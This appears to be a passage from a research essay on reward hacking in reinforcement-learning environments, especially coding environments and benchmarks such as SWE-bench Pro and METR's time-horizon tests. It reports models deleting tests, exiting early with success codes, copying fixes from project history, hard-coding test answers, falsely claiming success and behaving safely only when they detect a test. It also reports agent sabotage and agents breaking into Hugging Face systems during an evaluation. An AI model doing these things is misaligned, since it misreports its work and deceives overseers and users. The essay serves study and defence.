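1. For many programs, nobody can predict the result without running them.
2. Nobody can run a large environment in every way that an agent might act in it.
3. After any amount of testing, such an environment may therefore still contain flaws that raise the score.
4. A long enough search will reach some of these flaws, and training will amplify them.
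5. Each repair changes the program and what pays best in it, so testing has to start again.

Lehman and colleagues cite the first premise, a well-known result in computer science, to explain why algorithms can surprise the people who wrote them. It is true of programs in general, but people can still prove specific facts about a particular program. For example, if only one line of code adds points and that line never lets the total exceed 10,000, a reader of the code can tell without running it that no behaviour can score more than 10,000.

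A program can check every possible move in a small environment. A grid of 100 squares with four on/off switches has 100 × 2⁴ = 1,600 states, and with four possible actions in each, a program can check all 6,400 moves in an instant. The Atari 2600 is far too large for this. Its 128 bytes of working memory can hold about 10³⁰⁸ combinations, and although a game reaches only a small fraction of them, that is still too many to list. Even an exhaustive check only compares the program with a written rule, so if the score doesn't match the designer's task, the grid can pass every check and still reward the wrong behaviour.

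Steps 3 and 4 depend on what the flaws do. Many are harmless to training. Some of the bugs that Maniar and Banatt planted, such as floating objects and quest descriptions that gave away the plot, would hardly help an agent score. But whether a flaw is harmless depends on the reward. The climbable corner in Gordillo and colleagues' map would not matter to an agent collecting coins on the ground, but it would help one racing to the roof. A flaw that never raises the score can still do damage, as when BattleZone got stuck and spoiled training runs.

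Still, the designer only needs to ensure that no flaw the search can reach earns more reward than the intended solution or disrupts training, which is much easier than removing every flaw. The words "long enough" in step 4 also matter, because every real training run has a limited budget.

In the hockey study, high-scoring exploits apparently became scarcer as the search went on. Fuchs and colleagues continued one series for 30 rounds. Each of the first ten produced a strategy that scored at least 10 per cent of the time, but only three of the last eleven did. This conclusion applies to one player against one goalkeeper, with this algorithm and this definition of a different exploit. The definition used a radius of 2 metres, and a smaller radius would have made the list of exploits longer.

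The evidence on step 5 is mixed. The physicists who worked with William Punch gave up after their patch led to a second violation, whereas Sims's repairs were enough for his experiments. A much longer search might still have found more bugs in Sims's simulator.

The argument shows that no one can guarantee a large environment is free of exploitable flaws. It doesn't show that hardening is futile for a given task and amount of search. The limit on search is easy to forget because the environment's code stays the same while the agents improve. A team that plans to train ten times longer, or with a much better explorer, should retest its old environment.

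## Flaws in the software environments that train language models

Language models explore software far better than the agents that played Q*bert. AI companies now train these models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model reads a description of a fault, edits the code and receives a reward if the program passes its tests. The environment consists of the code to repair, the tools the model can use and the tests that score its work.

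Language models differ from the agents in the earlier cases mainly in how they find flaws. The Q*bert policies and Sims's swimmers found theirs by blind search. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about software, including how tests work and how people cheat them. It may therefore recognise a flaw, or infer what the scorer checks, before it has earned any reward by exploiting it.

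### What a coding environment contains

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how people usually build these environments. They find a bug that has already been fixed in a public software project, then reset a copy of the project to the version before the fix. The model gets that version and a description of the bug. When it has finished, the environment runs hidden tests that fail on the old version and pass on the official fix, known as the gold patch.

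A model can pass these tests without fixing the fault. It may be able to delete or change the tests, write code that recognises the test inputs, or make the program exit early with a success code. It may also find the gold patch, because a copy of a project can include its later history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the history.

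Most of these flaws are departures from the designer's task, since the tests run exactly as written. Copying a fix from the history is a less obvious case, because a programmer at work would be right to use a ready-made fix found there. It is an exploit only because the designer wanted to know whether the model could work out the fix itself.

### Informed discovery

An agent that picks each character at random from the 95 printable characters on a keyboard would type an 11-character command for an early exit about once in 6 × 10²¹ attempts. A model that has seen the command in many programs might try it once in 100.

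Training can then amplify it. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt an advantage of

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r is that attempt's reward. If one attempt in a group of four exploits a flaw and gets 1, while the other three fail honestly and get 0, the exploit's advantage is about 1.7 and the others' is −0.6. The exploit becomes more likely. If the other three had solved the task, all four rewards would be equal and training would favour none of them. Exploits should therefore spread fastest on tasks that the model can't otherwise solve, including tasks that a faulty test has made impossible. Once every attempt in a group uses the exploit, the rewards are equal again, so nothing in that group pushes the model back towards honest work.

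A model can also use beliefs about the scorer without knowing of any particular flaw. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about coding style. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded a certain style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The measure was

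grader gap = share of answers in the style when the grader rewards it − share when the grader rewards the opposite

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that always obeys the other authority has a gap of −1. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. When neither authority was the grader, the gaps stayed small and comparatively flat.

The same measure rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit rewards. In a separate example, a model asked for a random odd number answered 4 when a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers.

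These results show that training can make a model more responsive to what it thinks earns a reward. They don't show that training makes the model better at finding bugs, because the researchers supplied the beliefs. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to testing that by comparing two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which was trained more heavily by reinforcement learning, produced substantially more exploits. The extra training is the most likely reason, but a comparison of two models can't rule out others.

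### Loopholes that models met by chance

Language models still find some flaws by accident. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues planted loopholes in four training tasks, then tracked how well the models did the intended tasks and how often they cheated. Some of the models had already been trained to follow instructions, some had not, and some reason in writing before they answer.

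In one task, the model answered questions and reported whether its answers were correct, with only occasional audits. It learned to claim success regardless of the truth. In another, the model received harmful and harmless requests whose writing style indicated whether it was being tested, and it learned to behave safely only when the style suggested a test. In both tasks, models found the exploit by chance, received a reward and then repeated it.

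The third task was to summarise a text. The reward measured how many words and phrases the summary shared with a reference, so models could earn reward from the start by copying the right phrases, without first discovering a flaw by chance. In the fourth task, the model had to submit code in a structured file that also contained a score field. Models learned to change the score instead of solving the problem.

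The self-grading task shows how a flaw can depend on a number. Suppose, as an illustration, that a false claim of success earns 1 point if nobody audits it and costs c points if somebody does, while an honest admission of failure earns nothing. With an audit probability of a, lying pays on average when

(1 − a) − ac > 0, or a < 1 / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, the designer has to audit at least half the answers to keep lying from raising the expected reward. With a penalty of 9, auditing one in ten is enough. Even if the audit is perfectly accurate, running it too rarely can still train the model to lie.

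### Gridworlds in text

An agent that knows more does not always explore more widely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small grid worlds in which the agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures the behaviour the designer wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted nine of these worlds to text. The model saw the grid as characters and knew which character represented it and which moves it could make, but it did not know the goal.

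The Boat Race world resembles CoastRunners. The agent gets points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress round the track. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, moved repeatedly between two squares, stepping on and off an arrow. Its reasoning described this oscillation, but it continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four smaller Qwen models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters). Before training, the models did badly on both scores. After training in Boat Race, the two largest averaged about 22 on the visible score but close to zero on the hidden score, because they had learned the same two-square loop.

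The researchers attribute the exploits to the models' initial competence. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward from the start, so training reinforces that behaviour before the model has tried anything better. The researchers tried to widen the search with prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a bonus for randomness. None of these removed the exploits, and a larger randomness bonus made the models incoherent.

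Exploration seems to be only part of the problem. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 visible points from its laps, barely more than the 22 that the trained models got from the loop. If the episodes were comparable, the points would have done little to favor a full lap over the loop, even for a model that had found one.

In another world, Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones. Finding the longer route through better exploration wouldn't have helped much, because the shortcut earns more visible reward whenever the supervisor is away.

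Nobody told the models the goal, so it may seem unfair to call this cheating. *AI Safety Gridworlds* makes a similar point about its own hidden scores. Çağatan and Zhao tested the objection by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, and its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Not knowing the goal therefore explained much of the failure, but the thinking model scored 48 without being told.

Hidden scores can also be misleading. In an environment that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, the thinking model scored highly because it mistook the off-switch for an item to collect and walked into it.

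### When exploiting spreads to other tasks

An Atari policy that exploits a bug in Q*bert plays only Q*bert, so the harm is limited to that game, but a language model uses the same network for every task, so what it learns from one flawed environment may affect how it performs other tasks.

In their 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used training documents or prompts to give a model knowledge of ways to cheat tests, then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected. In other settings, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent, even on the code for the study itself. Safety training on ordinary chat conversations improved its conduct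 in chats, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

Three measures reduced the spread from cheating to general misconduct: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. Inoculation prompting doesn't help users who want working code, because the model still learns to cheat. But the habit no longer spreads to the model's other behaviour, plausibly because a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to defy anyone.

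Chen's team saw cheating spread more narrowly. According to IBM Research, models that had learned one exploit generally carried it over to new tasks and found further exploits faster. Training a second model on a cheating model's outputs also made it cheat more. An earlier Anthropic study, also in a controlled setting, examined how gaming a task's rules could develop into tampering with the reward itself.

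Each of these studies planted the loopholes, chose the environments or supplied the knowledge, so they show that the spread can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training. The frequency depends partly on how many flaws ordinary training sets contain.

### How many coding tasks reward wrong work

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) estimated this by asking a language model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the fault. Rajan then ran each patch that passed and the gold patch on the same inputs and compared the results.

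Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the attacker, wrote patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the gold patch in 22.4 per cent of 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8 per cent. The tests were the same both times, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the environment. It also depends on what the attacker knows. Both attackers had seen the first lines of the gold patch, and without them Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32 per cent.

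A patch that gives a different result isn't necessarily wrong, since a fault may have several good fixes. For only about 22 per cent of tasks, Sonnet 5.5 found a patch that gave a different result on an input mentioned in the task description. But some patches were blatantly wrong, including one that left out the fix only when it detected that either of two particular test functions was running.

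Rajan also examined patches that had already served as training data. A public set of 5,016 recorded attempts, all of which had passed their tests, had been used to train a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. He ran 873 of them against the gold patches:

| Result | Share of the 873 |
|---|---|
| Differs from the gold patch on some input | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input that the task describes | 19.4% |
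| A model reviewer judged it a wrong fix | 6.9% |

One of the wrong fixes detected the random numbers the tests would use and returned answers from a table. In two other public training sets, the shares of wrong fixes were 5.4 and 2.3 per cent. No person checked these verdicts, and a second model reviewer gave a higher figure for the first set, so the percentages are rough estimates.

Models cheat less often than the tasks permit. On the benchmark DeepSWE, an attacker found an exploit in 9 of 112 tasks, but Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models. The attacker was told to cheat, whereas the leading models were trying to solve the tasks. Leaderboard results are therefore weak evidence of what a model would learn from the same environment over a long training run, where an exploit that is rewarded once can become a habit.

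It is also uncertain how much a few wrong rewards harm a model's coding ability. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests made only a 0.2-point difference on problems outside the training set. That experiment measured coding skill, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues found damage mostly to the model's conduct.

### What flaws do to test scores

Benchmarks often use the same kind of task as training environments, and flaws in those tasks distort published scores. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because models had increasingly been trained on material from the older benchmark. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public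 tasks were broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI investigators judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, with a researcher making the final decision. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. The flaws fell into four main groups, which affect scores differently.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
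|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They demand details that the task never specified | Rejects correct work |
| Underspecified task | It leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce | Rejects correct work |
| Misleading task | It points to behaviour that the tests don't accept | Rejects work that follows the instructions |
| Low-coverage tests | They check only part of the requested feature | Rewards incomplete work |

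Only low-coverage tests directly reward wrong work. They were the main problem in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark's tasks according to the AI-assisted review, and in 9.4 per cent according to the engineers. Most of the broken tasks therefore make models look worse than they are. If used in training, these tasks would also penalise good solutions and leave exploits as the easiest way to earn a reward.

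Yet the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If the roughly 23 per cent of tasks that the AI-assisted review put in the other three groups had rejected every correct solution, no model could have scored above about 77 per cent without cheating. The models must have passed some of those tasks, probably in part because some correct solutions happened to match what the strict tests required. Models may also have reproduced the official fix from their training data or found it in the project's history, and the pass rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

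For some measurements, the result depends mainly on how the testers score cheating. METR (2026), which tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR considers it cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

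| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimates for the same model differ by a factor of at least 24, and none of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which makes the middle interval so wide that its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Q*bert's average had a similar weakness, although a list of the individual scores would have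 shown what had happened. Even a complete record of every attempt would not determine which rule to use for METR's estimates.

Exploits sometimes extend beyond the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### How developers check and repair these environments

Some developers now publish the flaws they find in their own environments. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training groups of cooperating agents in 147 environments and includes an appendix on hardening them. The appendix lists categories of exploit, including leaked reference answers, solutions that a model can recover from the environment, lookup tables in place of working programs, and tasks where a constant answer earns some reward. It separately covers network access, which an agent might use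 to find answers outside the environment.

According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. His attacker still found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. One solution was just a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments in the tests.

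Language models can write additional repair tests, but each test must be checked to confirm that it passes on the gold patch and fails on the exploit. When Rajan ran 105 tests that a model had written, 65 failed on the gold patch, so they would have penalized the correct solution. In one experiment, a model acting as judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A bug in his own software also made some repair runs load the wrong file, so 19 of their 20 target exploits differed from the ones he had verified. A later version that checked each repair by running it produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM training data.

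Systematic checks can find flaws that attacks miss. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark that grades scientific results, an AI agent tried to cheat on 61 tasks, with up to an hour for each, and failed on all of them. Rajan then took correct results for 40 tasks and corrupted them in known ways, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted corrupted results, including one that gave full marks when the key values were not numbers. The agent had attempted four of those five tasks without finding the weakness.

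Anthropic found no single root cause for the cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It reported that biased reasoning had decreased across successive production models, and it suspects that updated training environments are responsible. Its checks before release had not revealed misconduct this severe, so it added new ones. One is a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can solve only by breaking the rules.
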